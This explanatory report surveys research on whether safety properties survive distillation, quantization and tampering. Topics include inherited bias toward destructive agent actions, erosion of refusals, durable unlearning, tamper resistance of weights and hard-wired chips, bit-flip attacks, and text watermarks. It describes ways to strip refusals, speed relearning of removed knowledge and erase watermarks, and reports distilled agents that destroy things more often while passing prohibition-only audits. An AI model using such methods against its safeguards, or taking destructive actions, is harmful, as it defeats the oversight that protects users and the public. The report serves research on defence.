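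Part of that increase was unrelated to the teacher's bias toward deletion. A control teacher learned the same tasks in the same format but with reversible actions, and its student still chose a destructive action first in 6.9 percent of trials. Distillation on short plans apparently teaches a model to act at once. The researchers then let the agents investigate before acting and ran their commands in a simulated environment. The biased teacher's student destroyed something in 33.9 percent of episodes, compared with 11.2 percent for the control student and 6.4 percent for the original model. The biased teacher's student mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions on deleting, so it would have passed an audit that tested only forbidden actions.

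Nobody has found what carried the bias. A second AI model checked 1,200 of the filtered plans and flagged one. The keyword filter may have supplied the signal, because it removed between 39 and 84 percent of the biased teacher's plans, and the student could have learned something from which tasks remained. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase. Students trained on its text inherited none of that behaviour, as Mansurov and colleagues would have predicted.

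Transfer between model families was weaker here as well. Qwen students taught by the Llama teacher chose a destructive action first in an average of 25.5 percent of trials, compared with 16.2 percent for the original Qwen model. In one of the three runs, the student's rate was well below the original model's.

### How harmless training wears refusals away

A well-behaved teacher doesn't guarantee a well-behaved student either. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into students from the same families that already refused most harmful requests. They used logits and reference answers to ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests each student complied with on the test where its safety declined most.

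| Student and test | Before | Distilled without chat markers | Distilled with chat markers | Ordinary fine-tuning with chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Including the chat format's markers in the training prompts made the students more helpful and also much more willing to help with harmful requests. The last column shows that training on the reference answers alone weakened safety as much in Gemma and Qwen, which suggests that distillation is not the main cause. In Llama, the teacher's probabilities seem to have weakened safety further.

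The damage was visible in the students' activations. With chat markers, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.75 with the original student's direction. Without them, the similarity was at least 0.97, about as high as Kadadekar found in quantized copies. Distillation can therefore change a model's internal representation of harm much more than quantization does, even when the student keeps its architecture and starts from its old weights.

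Budathoki and colleagues recommend leaving the markers out during training and using them only in deployment. This helped in most of their tests, though less reliably when users also left the markers out. On SORRY-Bench without markers, Gemma complied with 71.5 percent of requests after distillation with markers and 41.0 percent after distillation without them, while Qwen complied with 54.1 percent after distillation with markers and 57.7 percent without. They also attribute most of the damage to the format on the student's side, but their results only partly support this. When Llama had the markers and its teacher did not, compliance on HarmBench was 13.4 percent, close to the 12.2 percent it started with, and the large loss appeared when both had them.

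### Knowledge that stays behind

Distillation doesn't pass on everything in the teacher, which can help a developer who wants a model to forget something. When unlearning had suppressed Harry Potter text in a model, rounding the weights to four bits restored much of it, because the knowledge was still in the weights. A student that starts from newly initialized weights doesn't have this suppressed knowledge to restore.

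In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues tried to remove Korean from a model of 100 million weights that had learned English and Korean. For comparison, they trained an *oracle*, a model with the same architecture that had only seen English. They then distilled the oracle into two students, one that started from the bilingual model and one that started from random weights. Both students matched the oracle's outputs almost perfectly on English and Korean text. But when the researchers trained all three models on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the oracle.

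The two models compute nearly the same function but differ in a way that matters for safety. Comparing their outputs before the retraining would not have shown which one had really lost its Korean ability.

Oracle models, which are trained on filtered data, are rarely available because making one requires finding and removing every relevant document before training. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a student with random weights. The students relearned the removed knowledge much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases nearly as slowly as an oracle. The same approach worked for a model meant to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, although the student performed poorly when the unlearning step had been ineffective.

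Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. If $\theta$ is the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is random noise, the student starts from

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to erase and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. A larger $\alpha$ made the forgetting more durable and the repair slower. At the strongest settings this matched the durability of training on perfectly filtered data for 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It was less successful on an existing 2-billion-weight model and questions about biological and cyber weapons. Relearning was slower there too, but the model lost 4.88 points on a test of general knowledge, and other methods reached a similar balance. The researchers suspect that they trained for too short a time, on text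 amounting to only 0.015 percent of the model's original training data.

This result is in some tension with subliminal learning, in which students pick up traits that the training data seems not to contain. The starting weights probably explain most of the tension, because hidden traits pass most strongly to a student that shares its teacher's starting weights, and Lee and colleagues deliberately used students that did not. A preference for one animal is also a far smaller thing to transmit than a language. Still, a fresh student may not be free of everything hidden in its teacher, given that Granite shifted towards a Qwen teacher's attitude to harm.

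### Whether illicit copies keep their safeguards

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said that distillation is often legitimate, but that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards American companies build against uses such as bioweapons development. The statement cites no safety tests of the resulting models. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and used the statement to argue for export controls on chips.

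Whether a distilled model inherits its teacher's safeguards depends on the type of safeguard. Filters that run on Anthropic's servers are not part of Claude, so training on Claude's replies cannot copy them. But they may still affect a student model by blocking answers it would have learned from. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did well on general benchmarks but trailed American models at exploiting software vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters had blocked the answers K3 would have needed to learn this skill. British government testers had switched off such filters on the American models, so the gap is consistent with this explanation, but it is equally consistent with Moonshot having put less effort into hacking skills.

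A student model could learn Claude's refusals, but only if the copier's prompts elicit them. According to Anthropic, the campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, where Claude has little reason to refuse. The experiments on harmless data suggest that a student would learn few refusals from such material and might lose some of its own. A copier can also pass on restrictions deliberately. For example, Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects.

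A developer may also leave safeguards out on purpose. Anthropic said on X that foreign labs can remove safeguards from the models they distill, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of industrial-scale copying*. Any developer who controls a model's training can do this, whether or not they copied anything. Anthropic's claim is about the copier's intentions, so experiments on distillation have no bearing on it.

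Government tests give some idea of how the models behave. In 2025, before Anthropic made its accusation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. CAISI tests AI models for NIST, the US standards agency. In July 2026, according to NIST, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Safeguards evidently vary among Chinese open-weight models. NIST (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, from a company that Anthropic did not accuse, appeared more resistant to jailbreaks than the others tested. NIST adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

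None of this shows that distillation caused the weakness. K3 might have attempted the same operations even if Moonshot had never used Claude's output. Testing Anthropic's claim would require comparing a model before and after training on Claude's replies, alongside a control trained on a similar amount of other text, and only the accused developers could easily do that. An outside audit can at least separate the effects of the provider's filter from those of the model. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 through Moonshot's own service, with its filter, and from the published weights on another host, without one. But reasoning was on in the first setup and off in the second, so a difference between them could come from the filter or from the reasoning setting.

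Anthropic's prediction is certain for filters and plausible for learned refusals, but it has not been tested on the models it concerns. Whether the copying was illicit makes little difference. A company that distills its own model with the same kind of prompts faces the same loss and has to train and test the student's refusals again.

Public replies from the three companies are hard to find. In 2026, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build K3, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the charge lacked any actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry's reply, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in translation as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, does not discuss safeguards.

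## Tamper resistance in weights and in devices

Rounding and distillation usually damage a model's safeguards by accident. Anyone who has the weights can also change them on purpose, and developers of open-weight models want their safeguards to survive that too. *Tamper resistance* is how well a safeguard holds against someone who has the protected weights or device and a stated budget for changing them. So far, no method has made refusals very tamper-resistant. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, though researchers disagree about how much better.

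### A safeguard and a budget

Let $C_B$ be all the changes that someone could make to the weights $\theta$ with a budget $B$, which might be a number of training steps or a sum of money. Let $H$ measure harm, for example by how fully the altered model answers harmful requests. The safeguard holds at budget $B$ if

$$\max_{c \in C_B} H\big(c(\theta)\big) \le h$$

for some threshold $h$. Calling a model tamper-resistant therefore means little without a figure for $B$. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, turn the definition around and ask how many training updates the fastest attack in a stated family needs to reach its goal. The safeguard holds at any budget below that number.

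Testers can't try every change, so they can prove that a safeguard fails at some budget but not that it holds. They also have to decide which altered models count as successful attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts only those that keep most of their general ability. In its main tests, a model could lose no more than a tenth of its score on a knowledge test. Without that limit, the most harmful-looking version of one 8-billion-weight Qwen model scored 18 percent on the knowledge test, down from 59. That version agreed to almost anything but was probably not much use to anyone planning harm.

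Tamper resistance means something different for devices than for weights. A device is tamper-resistant if an attacker with a given budget of tools, skill and time with the hardware can't alter it without destroying the secrets inside or leaving evidence. One example is a payment terminal that wipes its keys when someone opens the case. This resistance is a property of the hardware, so a copy of the data doesn't have it.

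Robustness to prompts also differs from tamper resistance, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. The five models mentioned earlier were fairly robust to prompts but had very little tamper resistance. They refused most harmful requests until researchers removed one direction from their activations.

### Why weights alone cannot carry a guarantee

The case against relying on weights is short:

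1. Someone who holds a model's weights can run any computation on them, including more training.
2. A learned safeguard is a pattern in those same weights. It can make a change more expensive, but it can't forbid one.
3. So the safeguard fails against a large enough budget.

I think a model's safeguard stops mattering at roughly the budget needed to train a comparable model from scratch, because anyone who can afford that doesn't need to defeat the safeguard. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) excludes such people from its analysis, along with anyone able to distil the model. It is still an open question how much less than that an attacker could spend and still defeat a safeguard.

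Their paper answers this for one broad class of defences, which work by making further training slow. Training reduces a model's error, or *loss*, in small steps, and where the loss curves sharply the steps have to be smaller to avoid overshooting. Let $L$ be the sharpest curvature and $d$ the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. In the favourable case of a bowl-shaped loss, the best method of the usual kind gets within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss in about

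$$\sqrt{\frac{2Ld^2}{\epsilon}}$$

steps. Raising $L$ a hundredfold therefore multiplies the number of steps by ten. The researchers built a defence, SpecDef, that raises $L$ by rewriting some of the weights and adding layers that cancel the effect on the model's outputs. Applying it to ten layers of the smaller gpt-oss model took less than 15 seconds.

The researchers then proved that someone with sufficient knowledge can undo this whole class of defence, including SpecDef, and that the work required grows only in proportion to the size of the model. In encryption, by contrast, each extra bit in a key doubles the work of guessing it and adds almost no work for the owner. They still see a use for SpecDef against accidental misuse.

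A defender of learned safeguards can reply that making them harder to remove still helps in practice. Most people who download a model don't plan to spend weeks altering it, and many safeguards are lost through ordinary retraining by people who meant no harm. This is a good reply for accidents but a weaker one for deliberate misuse, because one person can alter a model and publish the result for everyone else to download. For misuse, the difficulty of removing a safeguard should therefore be judged against the resources of the most capable person willing to do it.

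The other reply is that further training can't recover knowledge the model never had. Whoever holds the weights would have to supply that knowledge, and may not be able to.

### Training a model to resist change

The best-known attempt at the first kind of protection is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a training method that Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. The developer hopes that real attacks will resemble the simulated ones closely enough to fail too.

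*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two re-evaluations which found that TAR struggled to resist retraining and made models less fluent and less capable. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues measured how long an 8-billion-weight Llama model took to regain suppressed biology knowledge. With the gentlest training setting they tried, the TAR version had recovered almost nothing after 510 steps. With faster settings, it was back above 60 percent on the test after about 66 steps. TAR still did comparatively well, since none of the eight other published methods lasted more than 50 steps at the setting where it was weakest. But a tester who had tried only the gentlest setting would have overestimated TAR's resistance to retraining.

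Disagreements of this sort are common. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues in which developers often reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers could confirm several hundred at most. TamperBench is meant to make such claims comparable by running 40 trials for each pair of attack and model to find the best settings. It covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of change, some of them harmless retraining. It scores the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (refusal or useless) to 1 (fully and convincingly helpful).

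Attacks could push each of the 21 models above 0.74 while preserving at least nine-tenths of its knowledge score. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The few larger models tested were no more resistant. Under the same attack, a 70-billion-weight Llama model reached 0.93 and an 8-billion-weight Llama model reached 0.83.

TAR lowered the worst score for that smaller Llama model from 0.88 to about 0.76. However, before any attack, the TAR version scored only about 18 percent on the knowledge test, compared with 45 percent for the original. Eight points of the loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Llama models with two other defences scored 7 to 9 percent, about what guessing would give on a ten-option test, and their average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

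Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack limited to 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up 2 percent of the data. After they tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, the harmfulness of the retrained Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but on a Llama model it fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher for every defence they tuned in this way. Booster may well be useful to a company that lets customers retrain a model on its own servers and can limit what they do, but nobody can enforce such limits on weights that anyone can download.

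### Knowledge the model never had

*Deep Ignorance* tests the second reply. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens each. For some, they first removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons. The stronger of their two filters dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. The weaker filter was the same in that stage, but in the last stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier that could keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

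The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They then retrained the models on up to 305 million tokens of related scientific text across 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this substantially, and the researchers estimated that their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of earlier safeguards. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated *circuit breaking*, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its own activations on harmful material. Circuit breaking had worked about as well as filtering against ordinary questions and prompts.

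O'Brien and colleagues say this retraining budget is not large in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips and used roughly 0.06 percent as much text as the original training. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They think suitable text may be harder to get than computing power, and point out that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how the effort of collecting it relates to what a model learns from it.

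A filtered model can resist changes to its weights and still fail because of text in the prompt. When the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it and answered well. Circuit breaking helped against supplied text but was vulnerable to changes to the weights. The two methods therefore complement each other, but no model withstood retraining and supplied text together.

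Filtering also does little for refusals. When other teams removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, the models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for a general willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can learn from almost any text. If so, the second reply holds for some knowledge, but the original argument still applies to refusals.

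### The same model, easier to retrain

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenge the result for knowledge as well. Different weights can compute exactly the same function, as in the earlier example of doubling some weights and halving others, but may respond differently to further training.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose the input $x$ is always $1$ or $-1$, the model outputs $abx$, and an attacker wants it to output $x$. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. Now compare two releases:

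- With $a=0$ and $b=1$, the output is always zero and reveals nothing about the right answer. One training step of size 1 changes $a$ by $-(ab-1)b = 1$, which makes the model perfect.
- With $a=0$ and $b=0$, the output is also always zero. The steps for $a$ and $b$ are now both zero, so this kind of training never gets anywhere.

No output test could distinguish the two models, and neither contains any of the forbidden information. Yet one fails after a single step, while the other resists plain gradient training indefinitely. So the absence of information from a model doesn't by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it.

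They then rewrote the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models in an equivalent form, which takes little compute and leaves the answers unchanged. The table shows averages from three runs of 293 training updates on WMDP-Bio, except for the first column of figures, which gives medians.

| Model | Updates to reach 60% on the questions used in training | Final score on those questions | Final score on new questions |
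|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slower | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The last row seems the most informative to me. The unfiltered model was trained on all the data, yet after the rewrite it looked more resistant than the filtered one. Slow recovery is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

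It's less clear that filtering achieved nothing. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues write at one point that the original findings are just artifacts of how the weights were written down, and later, more carefully, that their conclusion concerns these runs and this budget. I'd go with the later version. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one. With only three runs each, that gap could be chance, but it could also be real. The filtered model had also been sped up, while the unfiltered model was in its original form. And a model can improve on multiple-choice questions by learning tricks. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard WMDP-Bio test, so they built stricter versions. A few hundred updates on test questions are also a different challenge from 10,000 steps on scientific papers.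 Rosati, Carbo and colleagues agree that filtering can still slow an attack, but they reject using missing information as a guarantee.

### After quantization or distillation

Hardly any evidence exists on whether these safeguards survive an ordinary reimplementation. None of TamperBench's nine attacks involves quantization or distillation, and the *Deep Ignorance* tests didn't include quantized copies. In the closest results, described earlier, four-bit rounding undid unlearning, and distillation into a fresh student made unlearning last longer.

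We can make some guesses from how each method works. Rounding can't add knowledge from documents a model never read, so a quantized copy of a filtered model should still lack that knowledge. The copy might learn it at a different speed, though, because that depends on the form of the weights, which rounding changes. SpecDef seems more fragile because its added layers have to cancel its changes to the weights, and they may no longer do so accurately at four bits. It is unclear whether TAR would survive rounding.

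A distilled student copies its teacher's outputs, and the two-weight example shows that outputs don't determine how easily a model can be retrained. We therefore have no particular reason to expect a student of a TAR model to inherit its resistance to retraining. A gap in the teacher's knowledge should carry over better, as long as neither the student's starting weights nor its other training data contain the missing material. Of the two students in Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment, only the one with random starting weights was slow to relearn the language.

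A straightforward test of this would be to run the existing attacks on four-bit and distilled copies of the models in TamperBench, with the same budgets, and compare the scores with those of the originals.

### Faults in stored weights

Weights can also change without retraining. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and occasionally a bit flips because of a hardware fault or a deliberate attack. Most flips in a large model have no noticeable effect, but researchers have shown that a very small number in the wrong places can ruin a model's accuracy, or remove its refusals while leaving it otherwise usable.

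A model's vulnerability to faults depends on its number format. Zahran and colleagues (2025) compared four formats and found that an eight-bit floating-point format held up best, followed by eight-bit integers. Four-bit integers were almost as vulnerable as the 16-bit format that developers commonly train in, so risk did not consistently rise or fall with the number of bits. Damage done at 16 bits mostly survived a later conversion to eight bits, whereas conversion to four bits removed part of it. A developer who tests a model's resistance to faults in one format therefore has to test it again after converting it to another.

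Tamper resistance also depends on the memory chip. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin and colleagues tried the same techniques on three NVIDIA graphics cards and caused faults on only one. An operator could not tell from a model's ordinary answers which kind of card it was running on. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a single flipped bit. On the vulnerable card, it takes up 6.5 percent of the memory, slows the model by 3 to 10 percent, and is off by default. Whoever hosts the model decides whether to turn it on, and the developer who tested the weights may never learn of that decision.

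### A model built into a chip

One possible way to prevent people from rewriting a model's weights is to build them permanently into a chip. Taalas, a startup in Toronto, has done this, though for speed rather than safety. In February 2026 it unveiled the HC1, a chip with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. Co-founder Ljubisa Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times the previous best. 박 (2026) reports in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* that AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, including conditional payments, and plans to build the technology into its own AI chips.

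The factory writes the weights into *mask ROM*, a type of read-only memory, when it makes the chip, so no software can retrain or overwrite them. A new model needs a new chip, though CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers have to change and that producing a new design takes about two months. By the definition above, the base weights have very high tamper resistance, because changing them costs roughly as much as manufacturing another chip.

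The behaviour of the whole system is less fixed. Beside the read-only memory there is ordinary rewritable memory, which, as The Next Platform (2026) quotes the company explaining, holds the stored results for the current text and also supports fine-tuning. The operator can set how much text the model takes in and can load *low-rank adapters*. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer's fixed weights $W$, so that the layer calculates

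$$(W + BA)\,x$$

in place of $Wx$. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 needs 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in $W$. It can still change behaviour a great deal. On ordinary hardware, Hossain and colleagues found that harmful training with adapters raised models' scores to 0.81 on average, compared with 0.82 when all the weights could change. A hard-wired chip would therefore protect its refusals only if something also controlled which adapters it accepts.

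Removing adapters altogether would take away the quickest way to correct a dangerous flaw that testers discovered in the model. The operator would have to filter the chip's outputs or replace the chip instead. The HC1 is also a coarsely quantized copy of Llama, with three or six bits per weight, and Bajic acknowledges some loss of quality. As with any copy at so few bits, safety results for the original Llama can't be assumed to apply, and if rounding removed any refusals, that loss would be built into the circuit.

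None of this affects copies of the model elsewhere. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in 2024, and heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that a quantized version runs, very slowly, even on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap small computer. Anyone who wants an altered version can retrain the published file, so an attacker needs only enough resources to change the easiest copy, however hard the chip is to change.

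A developer could avoid that by distributing the model only as chips and never releasing the file. But the developer and whoever prepares the chip design would still have the file, so the protection would depend on keeping it secret, much as it does for a model that runs inside a secure enclave.

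## Watermarks: in the sampling code, in the weights, in the copy

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that lets someone with a secret key recognise the text later. Companies that sell access to a model usually add the pattern in the code that picks each token. Such a watermark survives any change to the weights, but it disappears if someone runs the same weights with other software. Researchers have also built watermarks into the weights. These hold up well under quantization but much less well under further training.

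### A slight preference, added up

The best-known scheme is KGW, named after three of its inventors. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) describes how it works. Before drawing each token, the software feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The software uses this output to select a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary as a "green list", adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token, and then samples as usual. Each new token changes the function's input, so the next position gets a different list.

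Suppose half the vocabulary is green, and at some step the green tokens together have half the probability. The boost raises their share to $e^\delta/(e^\delta+1)$, which is 65 percent for $\delta = 0.62$ and 88 percent for $\delta = 2$. The boost has much less effect when the model is nearly certain. If a token outside the green list has a probability of 99 percent, even $\delta = 2$ lowers that only to about 93 percent.

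The detector doesn't need the model, only the text, the tokenizer and the key. It works out the green list at every position and counts how many tokens, $g$, are on their list. In $n$ tokens of unmarked text it would expect $\gamma n$, so it calculates

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked 200-token text is expected to contain 100 green tokens. A text with 130 has $z = 30/\sqrt{50}$, or about 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high by chance. A 50-token text with the same share of green tokens would score only 2.1, as would about one unmarked text in 60 by chance. Testers therefore choose a false-positive rate first, then report the share of marked texts the detector catches at that rate.

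KGW raises the probability of some words above what the model assigned. The watermark Anthropic announced for Claude in August 2026, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, keeps the model's probabilities and replaces the random numbers used to choose words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows the digits can check whether the players used them. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026).

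Neither kind of watermark works well where the model has no real choice of words, as in a sum or an exact quotation. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) tested the family of methods that includes Claude's watermark on two models. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the detector caught 39 percent of watermarked 200-token prose passages and 56 to 59 percent of 400-token ones. On code it did barely better than chance. Failing to find a watermark in a short text is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it.

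A sampling watermark depends on the provider's sampling code and key. A company can round its model's weights, move them to another chip or replace the model, and its text will still carry the mark as long as the new setup uses the same sampler. Changing the inference engine is riskier, because the new engine's developers may not have included the watermark. Some ways of speeding up generation also change the sampling step. In speculative decoding, a small helper model proposes several tokens at once and the main model accepts or replaces them. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a watermark from Meta that uses one key for accepted tokens and another for replacements. The main model accepted the helper's proposals as often as before, but the watermark became slightly harder to detect.

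### Building the mark into the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also chooses the sampling code, so the developer can't guarantee that the output carries a watermark. A user who runs the model with llama.cpp can lose the watermark unintentionally by selecting a sampler that doesn't add one.

To keep the mark, a developer has to change the weights so that an ordinary sampler produces marked text. One way is to train the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself. In the KGW distillation described in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), the student learns to match the original model's next-token probabilities after the green-list boost, so it learns to favour the green tokens without having the key.

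A developer can also edit the weights directly. A method called GaussMark adds a fixed pattern of random noise to some of them, and its detector checks whether a text fits that pattern. OpenStamp changes only the matrix $U$ that turns the model's last activations $h$ into logits:

$$(U + \Delta W)h = Uh + \Delta W h.$$

The added matrix $\Delta W$ stores a limited number of green lists, and the activations determine which ones it boosts. Bakshi and colleagues designed it so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, which helps the watermark survive paraphrasing. Their detector caught 91 percent of passages from Llama-2-7B and 79 percent from Mistral-7B after another model had paraphrased them, at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

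OpenStamp's detector compares how probable a text is under the marked model and under the original. The developer therefore has to keep the original weights private, and the method can't protect a model whose weights are already public. The detector's score has no fixed distribution for unmarked text, so the developer must set the threshold using sample texts, and the false-positive rate may differ for other kinds of writing.

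### Which changes weaken it

Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked Llama-2-7B in several ways, made changes to it that users commonly make, and tested 100 passages of 200 tokens from each version. The table gives the share of passages detected as watermarked at a 5 percent false-positive rate. *Pruning* sets some weights to zero, and *merging* blends the weights of two models, often to combine their abilities.

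| Change to the marked model | KGW, trained in | GaussMark, edited in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Rounding to four bits (NF4) | 98% | 97% |
| Pruning half the weights (SparseGPT) | 100% | 94% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

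Rounding barely weakened the watermark, although four-bit rounding had undone unlearning, which is also an edit to finished weights. One likely reason is that the detector adds up a slight preference over 200 tokens, so it can still detect a mark that has lost some strength. Bakshi and colleagues also found little effect at the stricter false-positive rate of 1 percent, where neither four-bit nor eight-bit rounding lowered detection by more than about 4 points across four methods and two models.

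Fine-tuning weakens a watermark most in the kind of text it teaches the model to write. After Bakshi and colleagues trained watermarked Llama models to follow instructions, the OpenStamp detector still detected every news passage but only 70 percent of answers to instructions. For the KGW watermark trained into the weights, detection was 95 percent on news and 9 percent on answers. The results on answers are more relevant, since people who train a model to follow instructions presumably want to use it for that.

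More thorough training makes the watermark last longer. Gloaguen and colleagues trained one into a small GPT-2 model with about 9 billion tokens of text, instead of the usual 40 million or so. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, they detected the watermark in 91 to 96 percent of passages, compared with 66 percent under the usual recipe. On web text the detection rate rose less, from 73 percent to between 79 and 84 percent. The same training would take a lot of compute for a large model.

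Merging has a more specific remedy. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, simulate a merge at every training step. If $\theta$ is the model in training and $\theta_0$ the unmarked original, they blend the two with a random weight $\alpha$,

$$\theta_M = \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta_0,$$

and adjust $\theta$ so that the blend produces watermarked text. For Llama 3.1 8B, with one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51, at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Before any merging, the new mark was no easier to detect than the ordinary one, so the gain didn't come from a stronger watermark. It also carried over to two other ways of merging.

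Fine-tuning remains the harder problem. When Scharff and colleagues trained versions of the marked model on German or mathematics, detection on each version's own subject fell from about 98 percent to between 15 and 25 percent. Merging two of these versions raised detection above that of either one, presumably because both still had part of the same mark, but this helps only if the user happens to merge them.

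### Traces in a student

A watermark can also spread to a model trained on watermarked text. In that text, particular words follow particular contexts slightly too often, and the model learns a weak form of the same pattern. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, called this *radioactivity* and proposed using it to detect whether someone had trained a model on another model's output.

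The test is most powerful when the tester has both the student's weights and the texts used to train it. In *TextSeal*, the student was a 3-billion-weight Qwen model trained on about 2,000 mathematical solutions written by a larger model. Researchers fed these solutions back into the student and recorded the token it gave the highest probability at each position. They then checked how often the key favoured that token, counting each combination of context and prediction only once. The test clearly detected all three watermarks they tried, including SynthID. For the TextSeal watermark, the probability of so strong a result by chance was below $10^{-100}$, because the test combined more than a million predictions. A company that suspects a rival of training on its model's outputs might be able to run this test if the rival has published its weights and the company has kept logs of the suspicious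 accounts.

More often, the tester can only send the suspect model prompts and read its replies. The older test for this situation looks for too many favoured tokens in those replies. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive one, which has three stages:

1. For each reply from the suspect, calculate how the weights of a small, unrelated model would have to change to make that reply more likely, and average these changes. Do the same for watermarked text from the teacher, under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that the teacher never used.
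2. Remove the directions of change that ordinary models' answers to the same kind of question have in common.
3. Measure how closely the suspect's remaining direction matches the one for each key, and rank the real key among the decoys.

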